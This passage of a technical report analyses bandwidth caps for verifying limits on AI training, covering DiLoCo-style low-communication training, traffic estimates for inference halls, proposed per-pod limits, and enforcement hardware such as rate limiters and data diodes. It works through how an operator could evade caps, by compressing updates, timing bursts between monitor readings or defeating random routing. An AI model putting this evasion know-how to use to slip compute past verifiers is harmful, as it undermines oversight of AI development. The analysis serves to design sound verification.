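The method is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the parameters at the two sites drift apart during a round and each site then computes its gradients on a slightly different model. Douillard and colleagues found that pseudo-gradients from different copies were close to perpendicular for most of training. This makes averaging less effective as copies are added, because the average of M perpendicular pseudo-gradients of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. The average has about 70% of the original length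 with two copies and a quarter with sixteen.

Decoupled DiLoCo partly corrects for this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. In a test with 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, the change raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

### Sending the update in parts, and in fewer bits

In the original method, the sites exchange the whole pseudo-gradient at once and stop training until the exchange finishes. Over a 2.1 Gb/s link, they would train the reference model for 83 minutes and then sit idle for another 83 while exchanging the 16-bit updates. Streaming DiLoCo, the version that Douillard and colleagues published in January 2025, removes most of this delay. It divides the model into parts of three layers each and synchronizes them in turn, so each part still trains for H steps between exchanges but the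 link carries less at a time. For a 24-layer model, this cuts the peak load to an eighth. The sites also keep training while a part is in transit, and merge the result into their parameters when it arrives.

A part of the model that arrives late is out of date, which limits how slowly it can cross the link. In the paper's tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) by less than 0.2%. The paper recommends a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays brought little gain in speed. For the reference model with 500 steps between exchanges, the operator could stay within five steps and still use the link continuously by dividing the model into 100 parts. Each part would have 6.7 billion parameters and, at 4 bits per parameter, take 50 seconds to cross a 0.54 Gb/s link.

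Dividing the model also seems to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without dividing the model, in runs with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with 100 steps between exchanges, and after about 500 steps with the 30-step interval and other settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

The formula gives an average rate, so a link that idles between parts must be faster than the average. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with 20.1-second steps, Douillard and colleagues found in simulation that a 4 Gb/s link kept the chips almost fully busy, while ordinary data-parallel training needed 1 Tb/s. At the 100-step interval used in their other simulations, the formula would give an average of 1.3 Gb/s, about a third of the 4 Gb/s link's speed.

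The number of bits sent per parameter has fallen too. Douillard and colleagues send each value as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the size, and average the values at 32 bits. They found no sign of lost quality in models of up to a few billion parameters. Simply rounding to fewer bits does not work. Decoupled DiLoCo compared formats on a 2-billion-parameter model and found that 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09% relative to 16 bits, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

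Sparse updates can get below 4 bits on average by including only some of the values, usually the largest. Douillard and colleagues had poor results from setting values to zero, especially at random. Later methods add error feedback, in which each site stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, then adds it to a later update. Small changes therefore arrive late instead of being lost. One of these methods, SparseLoCo, compressed the updates for Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not test this kind of compression, but Rahman reports that it shrank Covenant-72B's updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

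If the starting point was 32-bit numbers, 146-fold compression leaves about 0.22 bits per parameter. For the reference model with 500 steps between exchanges, compressing to this level would cut the average rate from 0.54 Gb/s to about 30 Mb/s, less than many home internet connections provide. This is an extrapolation, because Covenant-72B has about a ninth of the reference model's parameters, and compression that is harmless with frequent exchanges may do more damage when exchanges are rare, since the values a site holds back are sent later.

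### Sites that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to work in step, so a failure at one delays the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, a version Google published in April 2026, drops this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends parts of the model to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and allows a short grace period for others. It then merges the parts it has received and sends the result to all learners. A learner that drops out can copy the current model from another learner and rejoin.

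The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. This would matter to an operator with a hall of 200,000 chips and a hidden site of 10,500, because the smaller site would process about a twentieth as much text in the same time. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested a milder imbalance, with four learners on an older generation of Google's chips and four on a newer one. The slowest learner trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added another 10% of random variation. With the grace period, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 55.3 on text, compared with 54.4 when all learners waited for each other. Without the grace period, the score fell to 51.4 because the syncer often merged the work of only one learner at a time.

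The same team trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners in four regions of the United States. The capacity between the regions was 2 to 5 Gb/s, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post about the project (Douillard, 2026). The exchanges fitted within the time of a single training step, and the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. The post says the run was more than 20 times faster than one with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because the conventional run didn't have the extra bandwidth that a company would normally set aside for it.

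### Splitting the model between sites

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. Sites that can't do this can use a pipeline method, in which each site keeps some of the layers, sends its intermediate results (activations) to the site with the next layers, and receives gradients back. SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) splits the work this way among many unreliable machines and reroutes traffic around any that drop out. Computation grows with the square of a model's width, but activations grow only in proportion to the width, so larger models lose a smaller share of their training time to communication.

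Pipeline traffic depends on the number of tokens. In DeepSeek's model, the activations for one token between two layers are 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kB at 16 bits. With a batch of 200 million tokens every ten seconds, a pipeline that crosses the boundary once would send 2.3 Tb/s of activations one way and the same amount of gradients the other way. This is twice the rate of plain data-parallel training, and the sites cannot postpone the transfers because the next layers need the activations to continue. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, makes activations up to 100 times smaller by restricting their form. A 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 23 Gb/s, still ten times what DiLoCo needs at 500 steps and 16 bits.

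A hidden site with thousands of chips would rarely need a pipeline across the boundary, because its own chips could hold the whole model. Douillard and colleagues count five values per parameter that DiLoCo must keep in memory: the parameter itself, two running averages for the inner optimizer, the saved copy, and the outer optimizer's momentum. At four bytes each, the reference model takes 13.4 terabytes. Excluding activations, that would fit in the memory of about 170 H100s, and the 6-trillion-parameter model would fit in about 1,500. Pipeline methods are more relevant to networks of very small sites, such as the 16-chip sites in Rahman's simulations.

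### How much quality the methods cost

The cleanest comparisons train the same model on the same amount of text, once with ordinary data-parallel training and once with a low-communication method. Douillard and colleagues did this for a method called Streaming DiLoCo, using two copies of the model with 100 steps between exchanges. With 35 million parameters, the loss was 3.56 for Streaming DiLoCo and 3.51 for data-parallel training. With 4 billion parameters, it was 2.26 and 2.25. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached 2.45 with either method, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data in total, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data-parallel training.

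Small differences in loss can correspond to a fair amount of computation. Between the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, ten times the computation lowered the loss by 0.24. On that trend, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to about 10% of the training compute. The published losses are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap at 4 billion parameters could correspond to anything from almost nothing to about 20%.

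The results in Decoupled DiLoCo also favor larger models and longer training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data-parallel training. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its data-parallel counterpart after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. These runs synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps, about twenty times as often as in the 500-step example.

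| Run | Parameters | Separate copies or sites | Link | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | Simulated | Loss 2.45, same as data-parallel |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 4 | Simulated | Loss 2.47, against 2.45 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | Simulated | Loss 2.26, against 2.25 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | Simulated | Text 68.0 against 67.8, images 55.3 against 56.2 |
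| Decoupled DiLoCo across the US | 12 billion | 8 learners in 4 regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Speed reported, not quality |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Contributors online | Internet | Similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about the same training compute |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Contributors online | Internet | Matched Llama 2 70B with fewer tokens |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, is now mainly of historical interest. It trained on a trillion tokens using basic DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. The contributors' machines alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of synchronizing, so they lost about 16% of their time. Covenant-72B lost only 5.5%, without using the streaming method. Its quality comparison with Llama 2 is less informative than it looks, because Llama 2 dates from 2023. Better data and training recipes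 since then could explain why Covenant-72B needed fewer tokens, even if the low-communication method itself made training less efficient.

### The largest runs so far

Rahman describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, had already reported a distributed run with 100 billion parameters, made with a variant called DiLoCoX. The parameter count determines how much data each exchange carries, but a model with many parameters may be trained only briefly, so total computation better measures how far anyone has tested a method. Even the Covenant-72B run is small by that measure, because the reference hall could perform as many operations in 100 minutes.

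At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips, but is optimistic that bandwidth will not be the obstacle.

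The shortage of chips is a problem for volunteers and start-ups, but not for an operator who already has 200,000. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that train across several of their own sites. Large companies already train this way, mostly with fast links. According to *Multicluster training*, an online collection of notes, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites with synchronous data-parallel training, OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft's network between its AI data centers carries up to 400 Tb/s. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

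Fast links cost little compared with the chips they connect. For a hypothetical run across 23 sites, Epoch AI designed a 4,800-kilometer network with 6,000 Tb/s between neighboring sites that would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Distance also matters little, because a signal travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds. Companies that can buy such links have little reason to risk an expensive run on DiLoCo, which might harm the model. The lack of a published frontier-scale DiLoCo run is therefore weak evidence that the method would fail at that scale. An operator under a bandwidth cap would have a much stronger reason to try it.

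### Rare synchronization and two large sites

Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the reference model with hundreds of steps between exchanges. Among the experiments above with more than a billion parameters, those with known intervals synchronized at least once every 100 steps. Douillard and colleagues observed that the copies drift apart when the interval becomes too long. Training the 6-trillion-parameter model over a 300 Mb/s link would require an interval of 8,000 steps, which is 80 times the one in their main comparisons.

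Rahman estimates that the share of computation that remains useful is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the interval in steps and α shrinks as models grow. For 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so the operator would lose 13% of its computation at 500 steps and 20% at 8,000. The estimated loss grows slowly even at very long intervals, but Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. If quality falls off sharply beyond some interval, a curve fitted to shorter intervals would not show it.

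Two large sites also have an advantage over many small ones. Douillard and colleagues found that four copies did worse than two at every model size they tried. Epoch AI, drawing on scaling laws that Charles and colleagues derived for DiLoCo in 2025, estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 copies would need six times as much as a centralized run, while two copies would need only about 14% more. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports no clear loss between two and eight learners, and a slight one at sixteen. None of these experiments had two sites with tens of thousands of chips each, or one site twenty times as large as the other.

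Losses of this size can cancel the benefit of adding a small hidden site, but not of adding a second large hall. The 10,500 hidden chips would add about 5% to the reference hall's computation. If synchronizing every 500 steps wastes 13% of the total, the joint run gets less done than the hall would alone. Two halls of equal size with the same 13% loss would do the work of 1.7 halls.

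## Choosing the bandwidth cap

A useful cap sits above the traffic that the hall's permitted work needs and below the traffic that a joint training run needs. Let T be the permitted traffic, h a margin for busy periods, R the link speed at which a joint run loses no time, and k the slowdown the verifier wants to impose. The cap C then has to satisfy

h × T ≤ C ≤ R ÷ k

Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing training by a factor of about 100, which would stretch a three-month run to 25 years. If the left side of the formula exceeds the right, no cap can both let the permitted traffic through and slow the training run enough.

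### How much traffic customers create

Cankaya's estimate of 600 Gb/s for the reference hall starts from serving figures that DeepSeek published. A unit of 256 chips has 32 servers. Six process prompts, and the other 26 generate answers at a combined 385,000 tokens per second. In the format OpenAI uses to stream answers, each token travels in its own message, along with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. A message delivering the word "Hello" takes 228 characters, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. Each unit therefore sends 0.77 Gb/s, and the hall has about 780 units.

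Almost all of this data is packaging. A token is an entry in a fixed list, so the hall only needs to send its number in that list. At about two bytes per token, the same answers come to 4.8 Gb/s, less than a hundredth of the original figure. A server outside the hall could add the packaging before sending the answers to customers. A verifier who wants a low cap should therefore insist on a compact format at the boundary.

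Prompts add inbound traffic. Cankaya estimates this at 1.8 MB/s per 256 chips, or about 11 Gb/s for the hall, assuming four bytes per token and little packaging.

Images need much more bandwidth than text. In Cankaya's experiments, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output data per chip-hour as a language model. If that comparison is with plain text at four bytes per token, a hall that made only images would send 2.9 Tb/s before compression. If only a tenth of its chips made images, it would send 290 Gb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also found that images produced the most traffic on their four-chip test cluster, with bursts of about 700 KB/s at one image every two seconds. Short videos took so much computing that their bursts were far apart.

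Cankaya describes the 600 Gb/s as the minimum traffic for a hall doing as much inference as it can. Less critical traffic, such as backups, could exceed it.

### Why a cap on the whole hall is weak

The table shows how much several caps would slow a joint run between the reference hall and another site. It assumes ten-second steps and chips that keep computing during transfers.

| Cap on the whole hall | Exchange every step, 16-bit | Every 100 steps, 4-bit | Every 500 steps, 4-bit |
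|---|---|---|---|
| 600 Gb/s (text with packaging) | 1.8 times | None | None |
| 5 Gb/s (compact text) | 215 times | None | None |
| 300 Mb/s | 3,600 times | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 Mb/s | 215,000 times | 540 times | 107 times |

A cap of 600 Gb/s barely hinders even conventional training. In simulations published in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a 569 Gb/s link was enough to keep the chips busy 80% of the time for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, with 20-second steps and data exchanged at every step.

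A cap of 5 Gb/s rules out conventional training but allows a 4-bit exchange every 54 steps, or every nine minutes. Many published DiLoCo experiments exchange data less often. Basic DiLoCo needs more bandwidth than the streaming version. In the same simulations, it needed 4.3 Gb/s to keep the chips busy half the time with 100 steps between exchanges, and 6.2 Gb/s to keep them busy 80% of the time with 300 steps.

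Shorter steps make the caps more effective. If the operator keeps to DeepSeek's largest batch, the hall finishes a step in 0.17 seconds, and a 600 Gb/s cap slows conventional training about 100-fold. But with 500 steps between 4-bit exchanges, the run needs only 32 Gb/s, far below that cap. A 5 Gb/s cap would make this run take about six times as long. With the much larger batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would need only 1.9 Gb/s, so the 5 Gb/s cap would not slow it.

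Chips that join the training run stop serving customers, so the operator could use their share of the cap for training traffic.

To slow the 500-step run 100-fold, the verifier would have to set the cap at 5.4 Mb/s. Customers of a large, busy inference hall need about 900 times as much, even in the compact format, so no cap can both slow the run that much and leave enough bandwidth for them. A cap on total volume still forces the operator to use methods that nobody has publicly tested at this scale, but it is a weak control by itself.

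### A hall that only trains

The cap can be far tighter if the agreement lets a hall train and the hall serves no customers. Training on 40 trillion tokens over 90 days, at four bytes per token, would bring 160 terabytes of text into the hall, an average of 165 Mb/s. Very little has to leave, and progress reports and error logs would probably fit within 1 Mb/s. At that rate, sending out one 4-bit update of the reference model would take 31 days.

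A tight limit in one direction is enough to spoil the joint run. The hidden site could send an update into the hall every four and a half hours at 165 Mb/s, but a tight outbound limit would keep it from getting the merged model back in time, so its own copy would diverge from the merged one.

The operator can also bring the text in on drives that inspectors have checked. Eighty 2-terabyte drives would hold all of it, and the inbound cap could then be as low as the outbound one. Drives make even more sense for a model that trains on video, because video takes up far more space than text. The finished model eventually has to leave the hall, which requires a one-time exception.

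### Capping each pod

For an inference hall, the verifier can cap each pod instead of the whole building. This leaves total customer traffic unchanged but multiplies the training traffic that must pass through the caps. Under a hall-level cap, only one averaged update has to cross the boundary, whereas under per-pod caps, each pod has to send and receive a full update.

Suppose the verifier divides the 5 Gb/s for compact text equally among the hall's 1,560 pods of 128 chips, so that each pod gets 3.2 Mb/s. A 4-bit update of the reference model would take nine minutes to send at the hall-level cap, but almost ten days at a pod's cap. The hall's total allowance would stay the same.

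Pod caps are a greater burden on the operator. The verifier has to control more than a thousand links inside the hall instead of a few at its edge, and some of those links carry heavy traffic. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on inference for AI agents, describes a standard Nvidia design in which each eight-chip server has a storage link of up to 400 Gb/s. Servers use this link to load models and to fetch the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model does not have to process earlier text again. Sixteen such servers could draw 6.4 Tb/s from shared storage, two million times the 3.2 Mb/s cap, so the operator would have to put storage inside each pod.

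Pod size is another constraint. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek spread each group of answer-writing servers over 18 machines, or 144 chips. A 128-chip pod is too small to hold such a group, which would make serving less efficient, but a much larger pod could do more training by itself.

### The proposed limits

The published pod limits differ widely. The last column of the table shows how long a 4-bit update of the reference model (336 GB) would take to transfer at each limit.

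| Proposal | Limit | Chips behind the limit | Limit per chip | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mb/s each way | 128 H100s | 8 kb/s | 31 days |
| Limit per server rack | 100 KB/s (0.8 Mb/s) each way | About 100 H100-equivalents | 8 kb/s | 39 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 2 A100s in the test | 4 Mb/s | 4 days |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gb/s each way | 72 GB200s | 14 Mb/s | 45 minutes |

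In 2024, Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1 405B to work out a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), which they call illustrative. Based on Meta's figures, a 128-chip pod would process at most 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, enough to give each of the model's 128,000 possible tokens its own number, the prompts would need 85 KB/s, just below the limit. For training, they assumed a low-communication method that exchanges updates a hundredth as often as conventional training, with each update a hundredth of the size. Such a run would still need 13.1 MB/s per pod, so the limit would slow it about 100-fold.

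That limit is too low for the faster serving speeds in Cankaya's estimate. At those speeds, 128 chips would generate about 190,000 tokens per second, which takes 3.1 Mb/s at two bytes per token. Without compression, the operator would have to run its chips at a third of their speed to stay under the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink tokens considerably, perhaps to less than one bit each.

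The limit of 100 KB/s per rack comes from a rough estimate of Google's traffic in 2025: 480 trillion tokens a month on about 3 million H100-equivalents. That is 185 million tokens per second in total, or about 6,200 for a rack of 100 chips. At four bytes per token, the rack needs 25 KB/s, a quarter of the limit. But the estimate averages over all of Google's chips, including any that were training or idle, so a rack that serves customers at full speed would need more.

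Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend 1 to 10 Mb/s between nodes and found a hard limit of 1 MB/s worked on their two small servers. But they estimate that inference on a modern node with 72 chips needs 1.4 MB/s, so the limit would have to rise with node size. They acknowledge that their limit is specific to their models and equipment.

A draft agreement that MIRI discusses uses a much higher figure, 25 Gb/s, to determine which groups of chips count as networked together. The drafters wanted a threshold that no private person would exceed by accident, and nearly all internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. If it were used as a cap on a hall, 25 Gb/s would permit a 4-bit exchange of the reference model every 11 steps.

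### Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design

Lucid Computing allows far more traffic per chip than Scher and Thiergart do, and still claims a slowdown of at least 350 times. Its design combines the cap with other restrictions. Each pod has only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model, and a router sends every customer request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact each other, and tools such as web search run outside them.

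The example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that serves a model with 6 trillion parameters. It could read 450,000 prompt tokens per second, which takes 5 to 6 MB/s of incoming traffic with packaging. If customers send many images, incoming traffic could reach 60 MB/s. Outgoing traffic would be 1 to 2 MB/s for text and up to 10 MB/s for embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. The cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, is about twice the highest of these figures.

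The claimed slowdown applies to a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the pod is meant to serve. Its training state, meaning the parameters and the other values the optimizer keeps, takes 480 terabytes, while a pod has 30.5 terabytes of memory. An operator who wants to train it has to spread each copy over at least 16 pods, so DiLoCo alone does not help. Each pod holds one stage of the model, and every token has to pass through all 16 stages and back. The slowdown is

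τ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × C)

where τ is the number of tokens per second that a pod could process without restrictions (12,000), S the number of stages (16), b the data per token at each crossing (about 8 kB after fourfold compression), f the share of pods that hold the right stage (1 in 16), and C the cap in bytes per second.

Without restrictions, each pod would need to carry 2.9 GB/s. The cap allows 0.125 GB/s, which slows training about 24-fold. Because the router picks pods at random, the operator has to send each message 16 times on average before it reaches a pod that can use it. Together, the cap and the random routing slow training about 380-fold.

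The arithmetic is correct, but there are reasons to be cautious about the result. Lucid Computing is developing the system it evaluates, and an AI research tool generated the appendix that contains the estimate. When the company published the design, nobody had built it or tried to break it. However, the estimate makes several assumptions that favor the evader, such as no equipment failures and perfect overlap of computing and communication, so the company's central estimates are higher, at 1,000 to 10,000 times.

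Most of the protection comes from the router. The company's example is a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which 110 pods could finish in a year without restrictions. With both restrictions, an operator with 10,000 pods would need about four years. If the operator could defeat the random routing, the same run would take about three months.

The company points out that if the operator decides which pods sit behind which router, it can place pods with the same stage behind one router, so that every message reaches a pod that can use it. To prevent this, the company proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to move up to 30 terabytes per pod through the cap, which would take up to 70 hours.

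The slowdown also depends heavily on model size. Four pods can hold one copy of a model with 12 trillion parameters, twice the size the pod is meant to serve. If the share of parameters active for each token and the data per crossing stay the same, the formula gives a slowdown of about 75.

The memory restriction does not apply to the 671-billion-parameter reference model. Its training state takes 5.4 terabytes at the company's assumed eight bytes per parameter, so each pod can hold a whole copy and the operator can use DiLoCo. Random routing hardly matters either, because every pod needs the same averaged update and can use whatever part of it arrives. A server outside the pods could collect the updates, average them and send back the result.

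Suppose 16 pods train the reference model this way, using DeepSeek's largest batch. Each step takes 2.9 seconds, so 500 steps take 24 minutes. A 4-bit update takes 45 minutes to cross the capped link, so the run takes almost twice as long as it would without a cap. The pods would reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about seven weeks. They make up less than 1% of a hall with 200,000 such chips.

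The company says that its estimate does not cover models that fit in one pod, but that the router and the cap still prevent runs of those models from scaling efficiently to many pods. This claim looks too optimistic for models of the reference size. The design is much better at preventing a model ten times larger than today's than at preventing another model of today's size.

A lower cap would help because the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap. A cap of 100 Mb/s would still be about twice what a pod serving only text needs. The slowdown for the 60-trillion-parameter model would rise to about 3,800, and the 16-pod run would take more than a year. Raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would reduce the slowdown for the same model to 38.

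### Separate limits for each direction

Training traffic is roughly equal in both directions, while most permitted work is lopsided. A verifier can therefore set each limit according to what the hall or pod has declared. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips generating long answers, which is slow and needs very little outgoing capacity.

Lucid Computing sets both the incoming and outgoing limits at 1 Gb/s because of incoming images, but expects no more than 10 MB/s (80 Mb/s) to leave a pod. An outgoing limit of 160 Mb/s would still be twice that. If the operator then defeated the random routing, this limit would slow the 60-trillion-parameter model by a factor of about 150 instead of 24. For a pod that generates images, the verifier would have to make the incoming limit the tighter one.

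### Averaging windows and volume limits

Permitted traffic comes in bursts, so a cap needs an averaging window, the period over which average traffic must stay within the cap. A cap C with a window W lets the operator send C × W of data at once and then nothing until the window ends. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s over 60 seconds allows a burst of 7.5 GB.

Averaging the cap over a longer window reduces waiting without letting the operator send more data overall. Under a strict 5 Gb/s cap, basic DiLoCo would have to pause for 36 minutes to send a 16-bit update of the reference model, which is 1.342 terabytes. If the verifier averages the cap over an hour, the operator may send up to 2.25 terabytes in that hour at any speed, so the update can cross a 100 Gb/s link in 107 seconds. Short windows hinder basic DiLoCo but not the streaming version, which spreads its traffic evenly.

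If the window restarts on the hour, the operator can use one full allowance just before the hour and another just after. A window that always covers the last 60 minutes prevents this.

Measurements can also be too coarse. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor takes a reading every 15 seconds, and they average about 20 readings over five minutes. They warn that an operator could time transfers to fall between readings. In 15 seconds, a 100 Gb/s link can carry 188 GB, more than half of a 4-bit update of the reference model. They therefore added an alert for any node that sends more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of 4.4 Mb/s. The volume counter keeps counting between readings, so it includes short bursts.

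A volume limit also makes it easy to calculate how often a node could send a training update. At 2 GB an hour, a node could send a 4-bit update of the reference model once a week. If the operator could compress updates to 0.22 bits per parameter, as the Covenant-72B results suggest, the node could send one every nine hours.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their monitor against DiLoCo with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, while inference averaged around 10 KB/s. The alerts caught the run easily, but the test was weak because the operator made no effort to hide the spikes. A 4-bit update of that model is 4 GB, so an operator could spread it over a little more than two hours and stay below both the hourly alert and the 1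 MB/s limit.

### Revising the cap

Any fixed cap will become outdated, because permitted traffic (T) tends to grow while the bandwidth needed for training (R) shrinks. Faster chips and better software let each pod serve more customers, which raises T. Better compression and less frequent exchanges lower R.

R has fallen steeply. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model training across two data centers with one-second steps. To keep the chips busy 90% of the time, conventional training needed 183 Gb/s, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3 Gb/s, and its 4-bit version needed 0.75 Gb/s. A verifier who based the cap on conventional training would set it more than 200 times too high for the 4-bit version.

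Scher and Thiergart tried to allow for progress in low-communication training by assuming that it would reduce traffic 10,000-fold. Compressing updates to 0.22 bits per parameter and exchanging them only every 500 steps would reduce traffic 36,000-fold. If that combination works for large models, Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s limit would slow training about 29-fold instead of 100-fold.

A verifier that waits for a published frontier-scale run before tightening the cap may act too late, because a government that achieved one in secret would have no reason to publish it.

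An agreement could specify how to calculate the cap and when to review it, instead of setting a fixed number. Lucid Computing recommends recalculating the cap for the latest chips, models and declared storage. The operator must supply much of this information and has an incentive to exaggerate its needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would start from a default limit and raise it only if the operator shows that its work requires more. The verifier could test such a claim by measuring the hall's traffic for a few months, but an operator expecting the test might inflate its traffic in advance.

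Even pod caps leave limited room for tightening. A 128-chip pod that writes text at the speeds in Cankaya's estimate needs about 3.1 Mb/s, so any lower cap would slow the service to customers. With the cap at exactly that rate, a run on the reference model with ten-second steps and 4-bit exchanges every 500 steps would be about 170 times slower. With exchanges at 0.22 bits per parameter, it would be only about ten times slower.

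## Enforcing the cap and handling traffic that must exceed it

The operator owns the hall's network and employs the people who maintain it, so enforcing a cap requires equipment that they cannot secretly change. The table lists the main options, starting with the hardest to undo.

| Means of enforcement | What the verifier has to trust | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cable | Its own link inventory and cameras | A new cable at a wall or panel |
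| Slower ports and transceivers | The record of which module sits in which port | A changed serial number, or more traffic than the old module could carry |
| One-way link | That the receiving end has no laser | Light traveling in the wrong direction |
| Two limiters in series, one made by each party | Its own device and the cabling around both | The two devices' byte counts disagree |
| One limiter under joint seal | The device's maker and its firmware | A broken seal, but a fault built in at the factory may never show |
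| Limit in a programmable network card | The card's firmware and everyone who can log in to it | A changed setting in the log, if the log is honest |
| Software counter on the operator's servers | The operator | Often not at all, unless another device counts the same traffic |

### Limits built into the cabling

Once a link is removed, the operator can't restore it by reconfiguring or reprogramming equipment. They have to lay and connect a new cable, which takes time and which a camera can record. Most halls need some connection, though. For these, the next strongest measure is to make the remaining ports physically slow.

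Five 1 Gb/s ports limit a hall to 5 Gb/s, whatever software runs behind them. The inspector has to check that the hardware cannot run faster, because many ports support several speeds and choose between them in software. Slow ports alone cannot enforce the strictest pod limits. Scher and Thiergart point out that ordinary Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times their example limit.

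In a one-way link, or data diode, a laser at one end shines on a detector at the other, and nothing can travel back. An inspector has to confirm that the receiving end has no laser, because even a single strand can carry data in both directions if the transceivers use two colors. The receiver can't confirm each delivery as it would on an ordinary internet connection, so the sender has to add redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild lost pieces. Diodes suit one-way jobs such as importing a dataset, but a hall that serves customers needs traffic in both directions.

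### Rate limiters in the cable path

A rate limiter keeps a credit counter that grows at the capped rate until it reaches a maximum. Each packet uses up credit equal to its length, and the device delays or discards packets when the credit runs out. Engineers call this a token bucket, although these tokens have nothing to do with text. In any period of t seconds, the link carries at most

C × t + B

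bytes, where C is the cap and B the maximum credit. A 128-chip pod with a cap of 3.2 Mb/s and a minute's worth of credit (24 MB) can send no more than 1.46 GB in any hour.

The limiter only counts bytes, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note. Deciding who makes the device is harder. A device from the operator's side might contain a secret command that lifts the limit, while the operator would worry that a device from a rival state could leak data or shut the hall down. A joint seal does not settle either worry, because it only shows whether anyone opened the device after installation.

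Lucid Computing suggests that each party could make its own limiter and install the two in series. The slower device then sets the speed, so a pod stays at 3.2 Mb/s even if the operator has secretly rebuilt its own limiter to pass 100 Gb/s. The operator will probably want its device on the outer side, where it can check whether the verifier's device adds any data. Cankaya applies the same principle to checking recorded work, which several different trusted machines would later repeat.

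Two limiters do not stop traffic on a cable that bypasses both. They also let each party interrupt the service, by accident or on purpose. Some network devices contain a relay that connects the cable straight through when the power fails, to keep customers online. A verifier would have to forbid such relays, because anyone who could cut the power could also remove the cap. Without them, a failed limiter would take its pod offline until someone replaced the limiter.

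Replacing devices would be routine at the scale of the reference hall, which would have 3,120 of them, two on each of 1,560 pods. If a device lasts 20 years on average, about three will fail every week, and each repair will require a technician to handle the equipment that enforces the cap.

### Limits in network cards

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, so it can limit traffic without relying on the server that holds it. NVIDIA lists its BlueField-3 at 400 Gb/s. AMD describes a mode in which its card sits in the cable path, takes only power from the server and needs no drivers on it. In that mode, an administrator who controls the server has no software on it that can change the limit.

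The card still has weak points. In AMD's mode, staff manage it over the network, and anyone with the right login could raise the limit. The verifier would have to control that login or require both sides to approve every change. A rival state would also have to trust the manufacturer's firmware.

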